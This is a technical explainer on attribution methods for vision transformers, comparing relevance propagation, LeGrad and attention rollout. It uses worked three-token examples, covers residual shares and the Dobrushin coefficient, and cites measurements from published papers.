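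The researchers also tested how much of the class score the selected features preserve, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On a supervised ViT, the basic circuit preserved 64.9%. Selecting features by their connections raised this to 74.2%, and adding LibraGrad's corrections raised it to 94.1%. The evidence for the connections themselves is weaker. Removing the selected features in one layer reduced the activity of the selected features in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for randomly chosen features.

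The method's main limitation is that a circuit can't show which patch passed information to which, because each feature is averaged over all tokens. A circuit is therefore more useful for finding out that a model relies on graffiti than for locating the graffiti that mattered. The averaging does make the calculation about 200 times faster, at a few seconds per image. The method also captures attention and the MLP only through gradients and doesn't explain what either does. The names of the features depend on human judgement, although the researchers tested whether 16 people who weren't specialists in the field could interpret the features.

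### A rule for every operation

Tracing the whole block requires a correct rule for each operation, so a change in architecture can make a method unusable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight image networks, seven of them transformers or hybrids. They could apply AttnLRP's published rules to only one, ViT-B/16.

The released AttnLRP software has no dedicated rules for the windowed attention of Swin, the linear attention of EfficientViT, or the attention in PVT-v2, MaxViT and MobileViT, so it uses generic rules for these models. Nishankar and colleagues left these results blank because a poor score could have come from the wrong rules instead of a limitation of relevance propagation. They also ran rollout only on ViT-B/16, because the other models they tested lack a class token.

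The gap for Swin looks easier to close than the gap for linear attention. Swin still uses softmax attention within each window, so the existing rules for products and softmax should apply once the software tracks which tokens share a window. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a different formula, so it needs a separate derivation.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes a more general approach called DynamicLRP. It passes relevance back through the elementary operations that the software records when it runs a network, applying rules to each operation rather than to whole layers. A new type of attention would need a new rule only if it used an operation the method didn't already cover. Nishankar and colleagues didn't include DynamicLRP in their comparison.

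## Per-layer sensitivity: the case for not tracing

Tracing relevance through the whole block requires a valid rule for every operation, and an error in one layer carries over to all the layers before it. LeGrad avoids both problems by measuring how sensitive the prediction is to each image location at each layer, instead of tracing information from one layer to the next. Bousselham and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in October 2025.

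### The calculation

LeGrad starts from a class direction c, the vector of weights the classifier uses to turn a token into a score for one class. If the ViT sorts images into fixed classes, c is part of the trained classifier. Vision-language models such as CLIP have no fixed classes but place images and text in the same vector space, so c comes from a phrase like "a photo of a cat". With these models, users can request a heatmap for anything they can describe in words.

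For each layer l, the method takes four steps:

1. Apply the classifier to the tokens that leave layer l, as if the network ended there, to get a score sˡ.
2. Compute the gradient of sˡ with respect to layer l's attention map.
3. Set negative gradients to zero.
4. Average over the heads and over the rows of the map, which leaves one number for each token.

With H heads and N tokens, the number for token j is

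Eˡⱼ = (1 / HN) Σₕ Σᵢ (∂sˡ / ∂Aˡₕᵢⱼ)⁺

Here token i reads from token j. The method averages these numbers over the layers, drops the entry for CLS, arranges the rest in the patch grid and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Because it rescales only after averaging, layers with larger gradients influence the heatmap more.

Bousselham and colleagues call sˡ a "proto-decision". They give every layer its own score, hoping to isolate what that layer contributes before later layers transform it. In their supplement, they write the score as f(Zˡ), a function of all the tokens that leave the layer. Such a function can average the tokens before applying the classifier, or use CLS alone.

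SigLIP pools its patch tokens instead of using a class token, so LeGrad applies the pooling step to every layer's tokens and takes the gradient with respect to that step's attention map. A layer's own attention map then affects the result only through the tokens the layer produces.

### The reasons for adding layers

Bousselham and colleagues object that rollout ignores nonlinear interactions between the attention heads and later layers, and that it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. LeGrad meets the second objection because a gradient has a sign, but it only partly meets the first. The gradient of sˡ passes through layer l's own MLP, but the score is computed directly after that layer, so the gradient doesn't reflect what later layers do. Gradient-weighted rollout accounts for more of these interactions because its gradients start from the final score.

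Another reason not to trace attention is that trained ViTs often attend heavily to a few background patches. Bousselham and colleagues call these register tokens and believe the network uses them to stabilize its internal computations. They argue that slightly changing the attention to such a token barely affects the class score, so its gradient is close to zero and it drops out of the sensitivity heatmap. In their example with the prompt "basket", gradient-weighted rollout highlights the basket only faintly amid noise, while LeGrad's map is more focused.

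The supplement reports the near-zero gradients as an empirical observation but gives no figures. They are also hard to reconcile with the noise in gradient-weighted rollout, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. A gradient of almost zero should remove a background token there too, unless the token's attention is large enough to compensate, which is possible. An average weight in ViT-Base is about 0.005, so a token with a weight of 0.5 disappears from the product only if its gradient is well below a hundredth of a typical patch's. The two methods also take gradients of different scores, so their gradients for the same token may differ.

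Gradients don't always filter out the background. On SigLIP, every method that Bousselham and colleagues tested, including LeGrad, highlighted the same background regions whatever the prompt. To correct this, they computed a second heatmap for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked every location that scored above 0.8 in it.

Adding layers also avoids the problem that Cui and Fan found in gradient-weighted rollout, which multiplies contributions by contributions. Bousselham and colleagues also claim that gradients from different layers can be added without rescaling. They compare LeGrad with GradCAM, an older method for convolutional networks that weights the network's internal features by their average gradient. Adding GradCAM's maps over all layers of ViT-B/16 raised its score for locating objects only from 8.72 to 9.51. They attribute the small gain to the features, whose values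 span different ranges in different layers.

They don't report a version of GradCAM with rescaled layers, which would test this explanation. Gradients can also differ in scale between layers. A ViT normalizes a token before classifying it, dividing it by its spread. If the residual stream grows from layer to layer, the same attention output changes the score less in a late layer than in an early one. A layer's weight in LeGrad's sum therefore reflects both how much the layer matters for the class and how large its tokens are.

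The best argument for combining layers is that no single layer is right for every case. Bousselham and colleagues measured the average gradient inside the outlines of objects in the PascalVOC image collection. In ViT-L/14, it was largest in the last layer for two sets of trained weights and in the second-to-last layer for a third. The class "person" was an exception across model sizes, with more sensitivity in the middle layers. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes people early because they are so common in the training data. Someone who relied on one layer would have to choose it again for every model and class. The published curves don't show how much the layers differ, because they are scaled so that the strongest layer is 1 and the weakest is 0.

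LeGrad is also fast. In a comparison over 1,000 images, it was only slightly slower than GradCAM, which uses a single layer, and significantly faster than gradient-weighted rollout. Bousselham and colleagues attribute the difference from rollout to LeGrad using sums instead of matrix multiplication, but the multiplication takes too little computation to account for it. In ViT-Base, the eleven matrix products take about 0.5% as many multiplications as a single forward pass. LeGrad does save some work on gradients, since the gradient of sˡ goes back through only part of one layer. The rest of the difference may come from how the two programs are written.

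### How many layers to include

Bousselham and colleagues varied the number of layers in the sum for three model sizes. When they removed the lowest-scoring regions first, the smallest model, ViT-B/16, did best with few layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as they added layers. In a second test, they used the heatmap to locate objects named in a text prompt. All three models did better with more layers, and the larger ones needed more layers before the results levelled off.

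They conclude that larger models gather information into CLS over more layers. This fits their heatmaps for "a photo of a cat", where the signal comes mostly from the final layers in small models but also from lower layers in large ones. But ViT-B has 12 layers, ViT-L has 24 and ViT-H has 32, so the useful layers could still make up a similar fraction of each network.

The results may also reflect a weakness in the per-layer scores. The classifier was trained only on tokens from the last layer. A later layer might depend on a patch of stripes to detect a zebra, even though the patch's token has no component in the classifier's zebra direction after layer 3. LeGrad would then give the patch a low or mostly noisy score at layer 3. Residual connections reduce this problem because they carry some early content to the classifier unchanged.

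*SkipPLUS* (2024) supports the view that early layers are a problem for explanations in general. It argues that existing methods combine information across layers improperly, and it proposes two techniques that work with any attribution method. PLUS combines results across layers, and SkipPLUS leaves out the first few layers because they are noisy. Bousselham and colleagues' results suggest that the number of layers is a setting to tune in LeGrad, although they present the method as having none.

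They also tested two other design choices: setting negative gradients to zero and using the tokens of intermediate layers. The numbers are again areas under the accuracy curve.

| Negative gradients | Intermediate tokens | ViT-L/14, lowest first (higher is better) | ViT-L/14, highest first (lower is better) | ViT-H/14, lowest first | ViT-H/14, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Not used | 47.81 | 20.80 | 57.57 | 21.73 |
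| Set to zero | Not used | 49.32 | 19.95 | 59.55 | 19.50 |
| Kept | Used | 52.01 | 16.80 | 60.28 | 18.26 |
| Set to zero | Used | 54.48 | 15.23 | 61.72 | 18.26 |

Intermediate tokens make the larger difference. With negative gradients set to zero, they add 5.2 points for ViT-L/14 and 2.2 for ViT-H/14 when the lowest-scoring parts of the image are removed first. This would be good evidence for separate scores if the versions without intermediate tokens still used the attention maps of every layer, but the description is unclear on whether they did. If they used only the last layer's map, the gain could come from having more layers.

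Discarding negative gradients adds 2.5 and 1.4 points in the same test. Bousselham and colleagues also tried shrinking them instead. On ViT-L/14, the score fell from 54.48 with none of the negative signal to 54.33 with a tenth of it, 53.25 with half and 52.01 with all of it. As in gradient-weighted rollout, the drawback of discarding negative gradients is that two heads that cancel in the network still leave a positive score in the heatmap.

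### What the gradient measures

A short derivation shows what LeGrad's scores represent. It does not come from Bousselham and colleagues, but it follows from their equations. As before, ẽⱼ is token j after one attention head has applied its value and output matrices. The head adds the sum of Aᵢⱼẽⱼ over all tokens j to position i. Everything that follows in the same layer treats each position separately, so

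∂sˡ / ∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · ẽⱼ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to the token at position i just after attention.

Suppose the layer has no MLP or normalization, and the classifier reads CLS. The vector gᵢ is then the class direction c for CLS and zero for every other position. The gradient for token j becomes c · ẽⱼ, which measures how far the token's transformed value points towards the class. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ doesn't appear in this gradient, so two tokens with the same value vector get the same score, even if one receives 90% of CLS's attention and the other 0.1%.

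Under these assumptions, the heatmap is the same whether the classifier uses CLS or the average of the tokens. With averaging, each gᵢ is c/N, so every row of the map has gradients of (c · ẽⱼ)/N, which is also the average over the rows. With CLS, one row has gradients of c · ẽⱼ and the others have zeros, which gives the same average. In a complete ViT the two heatmaps can differ, because the MLP responds differently at each position and normalization affects an average token differently from CLS. There, gᵢ also depends on what attention has added to token i, so attention has some indirect influence, but the formula still has no factor for how much attention token j receives.

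In the three-token network, c is 1 and a token's transformed value is just the token itself. Each score is therefore the content of the position as it enters the layer:

| Part of the score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Sum | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| True contribution | 1.22 | 2.20 |

LeGrad correctly ranks Q first and gives it 60% of the total, close to its true share of 64%. Averaging over three rows and two layers divides both sums by 6 and leaves the shares unchanged. The final rescaling always sets the lowest-scoring patch to 0, so it would give P a score of 0 and Q a score of 1.

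This order matches the contributions, but the true sensitivities to the patches are in the opposite order, with 1.22 for P and 1.10 for Q. LeGrad measures sensitivity to attention weights, and an attention weight has a large effect when the content it multiplies is large. A method based on sensitivity can therefore agree with contribution in one network and with sensitivity to the input in another.

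Bousselham and colleagues make two theoretical claims that the example doesn't support. They say that adding up the layers implicitly handles conservation, the aim of relevance propagation. In the three-token network, the sums for the two patches total 9.6, while the output is 3.42. They also say that the average over layers approximates an integral of sensitivity along the network's computation. Integrated gradients obtains contributions from such an integral only because it multiplies the average gradient by the change in the input, and LeGrad has no corresponding factor.

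### A high score for an unused patch

Leaving out attention can cause a serious error. In layer 2 of the three-token network, CLS gives position Q a weight of 0.1. If CLS moved this weight to position P, Q's score in layer 2 would still be 3.8, because Q's content is fixed before layer 2.

The error is larger if patch Q never reaches the output. Suppose that CLS and P put no attention on Q in layer 1, CLS puts none on it in layer 2, and the freed weight goes to P each time. After layer 1, CLS holds 0.6, position P holds 2 and position Q holds 3.8. The output is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.32, all of it from patch P. The next table compares LeGrad in both networks with two alternatives that start from the final output.

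| Calculation | P, original | Q, original | P, with Q cut off | Q, with Q cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, summed over layers | 3.8 | 5.8 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Gradients of the final output | 4.8 | 7.8 | 4 | 7.8 |
| Attention × gradient, CLS rows | 2.32 | 1.10 | 2.32 | 0 |
| True contribution | 1.22 | 2.20 | 2.32 | 0 |

LeGrad still ranks patch Q first and gives it 66% of the total when Q is cut off. Rollout would give Q a score of zero because no path connects it to the output.

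The second row uses the final output instead of each layer's own score, so the layer 1 gradients include the effect of layer 2. In the original network, the layer 2 factors of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1 add up to 2, which doubles the layer 1 scores to 2 for P and 4 for Q. The layer 2 scores stay at 2.8 and 3.8.

Including later layers changes how much layer 1 counts but not the order of the patches within it, partly because the tokens here are single numbers. In a real ViT, later layers can turn a patch's stripes into evidence for a zebra. The final output's gradients would reflect this, unlike LeGrad's early scores. But neither kind of gradient can show that nothing reads Q.

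The third row, which multiplies each weight by its gradient, does detect it. But in the original network this method ranks P first, because it attributes content from patch Q to position P. LeGrad therefore succeeds only in the original network, and attention times gradient succeeds only when Q is cut off.

The approximation that Bousselham and colleagues use to justify LeGrad helps to explain the difference. For a small change ΔA in the attention map, the new score is approximately

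s(A + ΔA) ≈ s(A) + Σᵢⱼ (∂s / ∂Aᵢⱼ) ΔAᵢⱼ

They measure each weight's influence by the size of its gradient. This ranks the weights correctly if all of them change by the same amount. To find how much an existing weight contributes to the prediction, one would instead reduce it to zero. The change is then −Aᵢⱼ, and the effect is proportional to weight times gradient. In layer 2 of the original network, removing CLS's weight on position P lowers the output by 1.96. Removing its weight on position Q lowers it by only 0.38, although Q has the larger gradient.

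The weights in a row must also sum to 1, so a network can't raise one of them alone. In layer 2, the attention-weighted average of the three tokens' gradients is 2.52. If CLS attends slightly more to position Q, and that attention is taken from all tokens in proportion to their current weights, the output rises at a rate of 3.8 − 2.52 = 1.28. The rate is 0.28 for position P and −1.62 for CLS itself, so more attention to CLS would lower the output even though all three gradients are positive. Subtracting 2.52 from every gradient keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the value for CLS negative. LeGrad sets values to zero based on the sign of the unadjusted gradient, so it can keep a token even when more attention to it would lower the score.

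In defence of LeGrad, a trained ViT is less likely than a hand-made example to ignore its best evidence. When the network shifts attention towards token j by raising its score before the softmax, the class score changes at a rate of

Aⱼ (c · ẽⱼ − average of c · ẽ under the attention weights)

Training on labelled images therefore tends to move attention towards tokens that support the correct class more than the average token does. If it succeeds, the network will usually use the patches that have large LeGrad scores. The factor Aⱼ limits this argument, because a token that receives almost no attention produces almost no training signal, however useful it would be.

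Attention can also be too narrow for some purposes. A dog may cover 40 patches, but attention from CLS to only a few of them may be enough to recognize it. LeGrad can still highlight the others if their values point towards "dog", which helps users find everything in the image that matches a prompt. This is less suited to investigating why a classifier made a particular mistake, because a patch can look like strong evidence for the wrong class without having influenced the prediction. Comparing each patch's gradient with the attention it receives would reveal such cases, and the network has already computed both.

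## How much of a token each layer carries over

Every tracing method has to split each token in a layer's output into the part carried over from the layer's input and the part added by attention. Rollout uses an equal split for every layer, token and image, whereas LeGrad and other per-layer methods don't make this split. The choice of split can change which patch ranks first, and most measurements of trained networks find that the carried-over part is well above half.

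### How the share changes the ranking

If r is the residual share, rollout mixes each attention map with the identity matrix as follows:

Âₗ = (1 − r) Aₗ + r I

For the three-token network, multiplying the two layers gives these scores:

P = (1 − r) × [r + 0.22 (1 − r)]

Q = (1 − r) × [0.4r + 0.70 (1 − r)]

P − Q = (1 − r) × [0.6r − 0.48 (1 − r)]

In the first two lines, the term with r covers paths that use attention in only one layer, and the other term covers paths that use it in both. The one-layer paths favour P because CLS attends heavily to position P in layer 2. The two-layer paths favour Q because position P attends mostly to Q in layer 1. P and Q tie at r = 4/9, or about 44%, with Q ranked first below that value and P above it.

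| Residual share | P | Q | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 4/9 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.275 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.043 | 0.865 |

The usual setting of 0.5 lies just above the balance point, so a user who chose 0.4 would see the opposite ranking. At 0.9, P's score is more than twice Q's. As r approaches 1, the ratio approaches 2.5, the ratio found by adding up the CLS rows of the two attention maps without tracing anything. The patches also lose most of their weight to CLS, but viewers can't see this because the heatmap leaves out CLS and rescales the rest.

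### What sets the share

In the three-token network, each layer adds the attention output at full strength, so one half is correct. Suppose a layer instead computes z + gAz, where g scales the attention output. The rows of I + gA sum to 1 + g, and dividing by this sum gives

r = 1 / (1 + g)

The balance point of 4/9 corresponds to g = 1.25. With g = 2, the correct share is 1/3, and the true sensitivities are 2.88 for P and 3.60 for Q. The attention maps haven't changed, so standard rollout would still give 0.305 for P and 0.275 for Q, which is the wrong order.

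Real ViTs contain such a factor, usually implicit in the value and output matrices. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) made it explicit to help deep ViTs train. Their method, LayerScale, multiplies each entry of the attention and MLP outputs by a learned weight. The weights start at 0.1 in networks of up to 18 layers and at 0.00001 or less in deeper ones. Touvron and colleagues note that folding these weights into the preceding matrix doesn't change what the network computes. Two ViTs can therefore have identical attention maps but very different residual shares, a difference that a method reading only attention maps can't detect.

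In a real ViT, the value and output matrices also change the direction of a vector, so no single g describes a layer. Researchers usually compare vector lengths instead. If the attention output is ρ times as long as the token vector it is added to, 1/(1 + ρ) is a rough equivalent of the residual share.

### Measured shares

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) took a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and divided the length of each token on the residual connection by the length of what attention or the MLP added to it. The ratios were much higher than in a ResNet, a convolutional network that also has residual connections. Raghu and colleagues also trained ViTs without residual connections in one block. When this was a middle block, performance fell by 4%, and the representations before and after the block no longer resembled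 each other.

The ratios also depended on the type of token. In the first half of the network, CLS passed through mostly unchanged, while attention and the MLP contributed a lot to the patch tokens. In the second half, the pattern reversed. A constant share therefore overestimates early mixing relative to late mixing for CLS and underestimates it for patch tokens.

Touvron and colleagues measured a 36-layer ViT. With LayerScale, the vectors added to the tokens were on average 20% as long as the tokens themselves, which corresponds to a residual share of about 83%. Without LayerScale, the ratio varied more from layer to layer. In a 12-layer ViT, a share of 83% would mean that information moves by attention in two layers on average, compared with the six assumed in rollout.

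The most detailed measurements come from text models. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block exactly into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. The second part includes the residual connection and the token's attention to itself. The paper's mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths.

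Across 992 Wikipedia passages, the ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. Rollout's formula gives 48.6% and 47.9% for the same models. To match the measured averages with the same attention weights, rollout would need residual shares of about 81% and 83%. Kobayashi and colleagues criticize rollout's equal split as unjustified.

They found two reasons why attention adds so little. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices shorten a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length. Attention also gives large weights to frequent words whose transformed vectors are short. The first effect depends on model size. In BERT-tiny, the smallest version, the matrices lengthen vectors instead, and the mixing ratio was 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

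These percentages don't transfer directly to ViTs, because BERT normalizes a token after adding the attention output, whereas a ViT normalizes it before attention and never resets the length of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains that the stream then tends to grow with depth, while each layer's output is about the same size at the start of training. Later layers therefore change the stream less unless training enlarges their weights, which the common practice of penalizing large weights discourages. In an extreme example from *Transforming Rank* (2026), the typical size of a token's entries reaches about 14.5 after 384 blocks with normalization placed as in a ViT, compared with 1.00 when normalization follows the addition.

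In language models that normalize before attention, the attention output shrinks relative to the token in later layers, as expected. *GatePrune* (2025), a paper on removing attention layers, reports that in LLaMA-13B the attention output is 1.4 times as long as the token in layer 1 and only about 0.08 times as long in layer 40.

| Network | Measured quantity | Equivalent residual share |
|---|---|---|
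| BERT-base, average | 18.8% from other tokens | 81% |
| RoBERTa-base, average | 16.2% from other tokens | 83% |
| 36-layer ViT with LayerScale, average | added vector 20% as long as the token | 83% |
| LLaMA-13B, layer 1 | added vector 140% as long | 42% |
| LLaMA-13B, layer 40 | added vector 8% as long | 93% |

Patch tokens in Raghu's ViT follow the same trend, but the CLS token follows the opposite one, which makes sense because it has to collect all the evidence by the last layer.

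A short vector can still have a large effect on the prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B adds much less to the stream than the first half, yet skipping a late layer affects the output about as much as skipping an earlier one. Shares based on length may therefore understate how much late attention affects the classifier's prediction.

### Why a better constant is not enough

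Replacing 50% with 80% would bring rollout closer to the measured averages, but using even the correct average throughout can rank positions in the wrong order. In the three-token network, suppose CLS keeps 80% of itself in layer 1 and 40% in layer 2, while positions P and Q keep 40% in layer 1. These four shares average 50% and roughly follow the pattern that Raghu and colleagues found. With them, Q scores 0.286 and P scores 0.257, whereas a uniform 50% ranks P first.

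A token's equivalent residual share also depends on its length before normalization. Suppose two tokens point in the same direction, but one has length 10 and the other has length 2. Normalization makes them identical, so both receive the same attention output. If that output has length 2, the first token's share is 83% and the second's is 50%.

Normalization can also change the direction of a token's vector, because it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales each entry by a learned weight. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalization before attention reduces the similarity between CLS and patch tokens to nearly zero. Attention therefore operates on different vectors from those the residual connection carries, although rollout treats them as the same tokens.

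The MLP also has its own residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema mention both connections but include only the one around attention in their formula. Leaving out the second can cause errors when the MLP's output contains a different mixture of patches from its input. For example, suppose a token stores 1.2 from patch P in its first entry and 1.6 from patch Q in its second. If the MLP adds −1.6 to the second entry, it removes patch Q's contribution from the token, but rollout still counts it. The omission matters most for CLS, since Raghu and colleagues found that the rapid changes to CLS in later layers come mostly from the MLP.

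### When attention cancels the stream

What attention adds can also point against the token and remove part of it. Suppose a token is (4, 0) and attention adds (−3, 1), which leaves (1, 1). The token has length 4 and the attention output has length 3.16. How much of the result did the layer carry over? The answer depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | Calculation | Residual share |
|---|---|---|
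| Lengths before the addition | 4 / (4 + 3.16) | 56% |
| Lengths after cancelling what points against the token | 1 / (1 + 1) | 50% |
| Share of a class score that adds the two entries | 4 / 2 | 200% |
| Share of a class score that reads only the second entry | 0 / 1 | 0% |

The second row splits the added vector into a part parallel to the old token and a part perpendicular to it. *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) explains that the parallel part only rescales the old token by a factor of 1 + α. Here α is −0.75, so the token shrinks to (1, 0) and attention adds (0, 1) as new content.

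In the third row, the old token contributes 4 to the score and attention contributes −2, which is −100% of the total. Rollout can't represent this because its weights are never negative and always sum to 1. The last two rows show that the correct share can depend on the class, even for the same image and layer.

Cancellation is common in trained ViTs. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cosine between the stream and what each attention or MLP step adds to it, in a small six-layer ViT trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The cosine fell during training and often became negative, which means the added vectors pointed partly against the stream.

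Oh and colleagues then changed the network so that each step adds only the part of its output at right angles to the stream. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B on ImageNet from 71.09% to 75.45%. The change would also make the residual share easier to define, because the squared lengths of the old token and the added part sum to the squared length of the result. Contributions from different patches could still cancel within the added part, so a trace would have to account for their directions.

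### Measuring the share for each token

Defenders of tracing can accept these objections and measure the share instead of assuming it. The method of Kobayashi and colleagues does this for every token in every layer. Once a token's actual spread is known, the method handles normalization exactly, because dividing all parts of a token by the same number doesn't change their proportions. The learned weights in the normalization can change those proportions, and including normalization lowered the mixing ratio in BERT-base from 22.3% to 18.8%. Individual tokens ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so measuring each one gives information that an average can't.

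ALTI and other vector-based methods extend the same idea across layers. For ViTs, Wu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for giving the residual connection and attention equal influence. Their method, TokenTM, uses measured lengths instead, but its very small direction factors shrink the attention part far below what the lengths alone would give.

Gradient-weighted rollout also has a residual share other than one half, but for a different reason. Its attention entries are so small compared with the identity matrix that the average Cui and Fan measured in ViT-Base corresponds to a residual share of 99.6%. This figure changes with the scale of the class score, so it doesn't measure how much of the token the layer kept.

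Measuring lengths doesn't solve cancellation, since it gives 56% for every class in the example. Relevance propagation produces the shares of 200% and −100% because it traces how each entry contributes to a particular class score. These shares are correct proportions of the score, though they can make the heatmap noisy.

Another response is to keep the fixed half and claim less for the result. *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) uses rollout to describe how attention connects tokens across layers. They say rollout isn't a faithful attribution of the whole model.

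### What a gradient does with the residual connection

Computing a gradient doesn't require assuming how much of a token each layer carries over, because differentiation handles the residual addition exactly. *DAVE* (2026), a method that breaks a ViT's gradient into parts, represents a residual layer as the identity plus an operator for the branch that depends on the image. In the three-token network with attention scaled by g, the gradient of the output is g(1 + 0.22g) for P and g(0.4 + 0.70g) for Q. The ranking of P and Q therefore switches at g = 1.25, which is correct, and no value of r has to be set.

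LeGrad uses a slightly different method to avoid estimating how much of a token each layer carries over. It takes gradients with respect to each layer's attention map, so it assigns credit in the layer where attention moves content and doesn't have to trace that content through the residual stream afterwards. The residual stream still affects these gradients through normalization.

Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient doesn't account for the size of the input it is taken with respect to. This objection applies less to LeGrad, because its gradients with respect to attention weights grow with the size of the value vectors those weights multiply.

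A more general limitation is that a gradient describes only small changes. In the earlier example, attention adds (−3, 1) to the token (4, 0). Suppose the network then divides the result by its length, and a classifier uses the first entry as its score. The score is 0.71 with the attention output and 1 without it, so removing that output raises the score by 0.29. The gradient at the actual token predicts a rise of 1.41, which is nearly five times the true change and would put the score above its maximum of 1.

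The prediction fails because removing the attention output also changes the length that normalization divides by. Integrated gradients, computed as the attention output grows from zero to its full size, gives the correct change of −0.29, but it requires many gradient calculations and a choice of reference. LeGrad avoids both by using a single gradient per layer.

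## What repeated multiplication does to a trace

Even with the right residual share in every layer, rollout still multiplies the layers' tables together. Their entries are nonnegative and each row sums to 1, so each row of a product is a weighted average of the rows of the earlier layer's table. This averaging reduces the differences between rows, so with enough layers they tend to become alike, and rollout then assigns nearly the same mixture of patches to every token, including CLS.

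The effect is easiest to calculate when every token attends equally to all n tokens. Write U for the table with 1/n in every entry. Multiplying U by itself gives U again, so after L layers the product is

R = 2⁻ᴸ I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ) U

Only the identity part distinguishes one row from another, and after 12 layers it holds 1/4,096 of the weight, or 0.02%. If the residual share is r instead of one half, the identity part after L layers is rᴸ. The last column below uses r = 83%, the average that Touvron and colleagues' measurements imply for a 36-layer ViT.

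| Layers | Identity part left at r = 50% | Identity part left at r = 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02% | 11% |
| 24 | 0.000006% | 1.1% |
| 48 | 4 × 10⁻¹³% | 0.01% |

A more realistic share therefore delays the loss considerably, but a deep enough network still reaches it.

### Measuring how alike the rows are

Real attention is uneven, so the general case needs a measure of how much the rows differ. The Dobrushin coefficient κ compares the two rows that differ most:

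κ(R) = ½ max over i and k of Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

This is the fraction of the weight that must move to turn one row into the other. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. With uniform attention and a residual share of one half, it is exactly 2⁻ᴸ after L layers.

Biccari and colleagues apply the classical theory of this coefficient to rollout. They prove that the absolute differences between any row's entries and those of v, the average of all d rows, add up to at most 2κ(d − 1)/d. If κ is small, every row of rollout is therefore close to v.

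The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Mixing a layer's attention map A with the identity matrix gives a table whose coefficient is at most (1 + κ(A))/2. Together, these facts limit the coefficient of the whole rollout:

κ(R) ≤ (1 + κ(A₁))/2 × (1 + κ(A₂))/2 × … × (1 + κ(A_L))/2

If κ(A) is 0.5 in each of 12 layers, the limit is 0.75¹², or about 0.03. Layer 1 of the three-token network has a coefficient of 0.5, and the table shows what rollout gives for a network that repeats this layer.

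| Layers | Weight of patch Q for CLS | for position P | for position Q | κ | Limit on κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

After 12 layers, all three positions draw about 80% from Q and 20% from P, so the rows are alike but still uneven. Biccari and colleagues stress this distinction, noting that the coefficient is 0 both for a perfectly even table and for one in which every token draws only on the same token.

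The limit doesn't guarantee that κ falls towards zero as layers are added. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so κ(A) is always below 1, but it can be very close. If two groups of tokens attend almost only within their own group, κ(A) might be 0.99 in every layer, and the limit after 12 layers would be 0.89. Since κ depends on the two most different rows, one pair of tokens per layer whose attention barely overlaps is enough to make the limit uninformative.

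A single layer's effect is also limited, because half of every row stays on its own token. With 197 tokens, the coefficient of one layer's mixed table can't fall below 0.497.

### What the heatmap loses

A heatmap uses only the CLS row, which is an average of the rows for the earlier layers, weighted by where CLS attended in the later layers. If those earlier rows are nearly identical, their average is nearly the same whatever the weights are, so the heatmap hardly depends on CLS's attention in the later layers.

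Suppose again that κ(A) is 0.5 in every layer. The first eleven layers together then have a coefficient of at most 0.042. Replacing all of CLS's attention in layer 12 would change only half of its mixed row, so it could move at most 2.1% of the weight in the final CLS row. An average patch has only 0.5% of the weight, so this could still matter for a few patches, but the rest of the map would barely change.

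Early layers influence rollout far more than late ones. In a hypothetical ViT-Base, layers 2 to 11 attend evenly. In layer 12, CLS gives half of its attention to a patch showing a dog and spreads the rest evenly. In layer 1, one background patch receives 10% more attention than the average patch. Rollout scores the dog patch about 2.4% above an ordinary patch and the background patch about 5% above it, so the background patch would be the brightest point in the heatmap.

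If the background patch had not had a small advantage in layer 1, the usual rescaling from 0 to 1 would have made the dog patch stand out clearly, even with a lead of only 2.4%. Small differences therefore only become a problem when slightly larger differences from the early layers hide them.

### Networks of increasing depth

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in trained transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They trained the models on data from 12,744 people, varied the number of layers from 3 to 20, and averaged the rollout tables over the people in the test set. The last column gives the coefficient for perfectly uniform attention.

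| Layers | κ measured | κ with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

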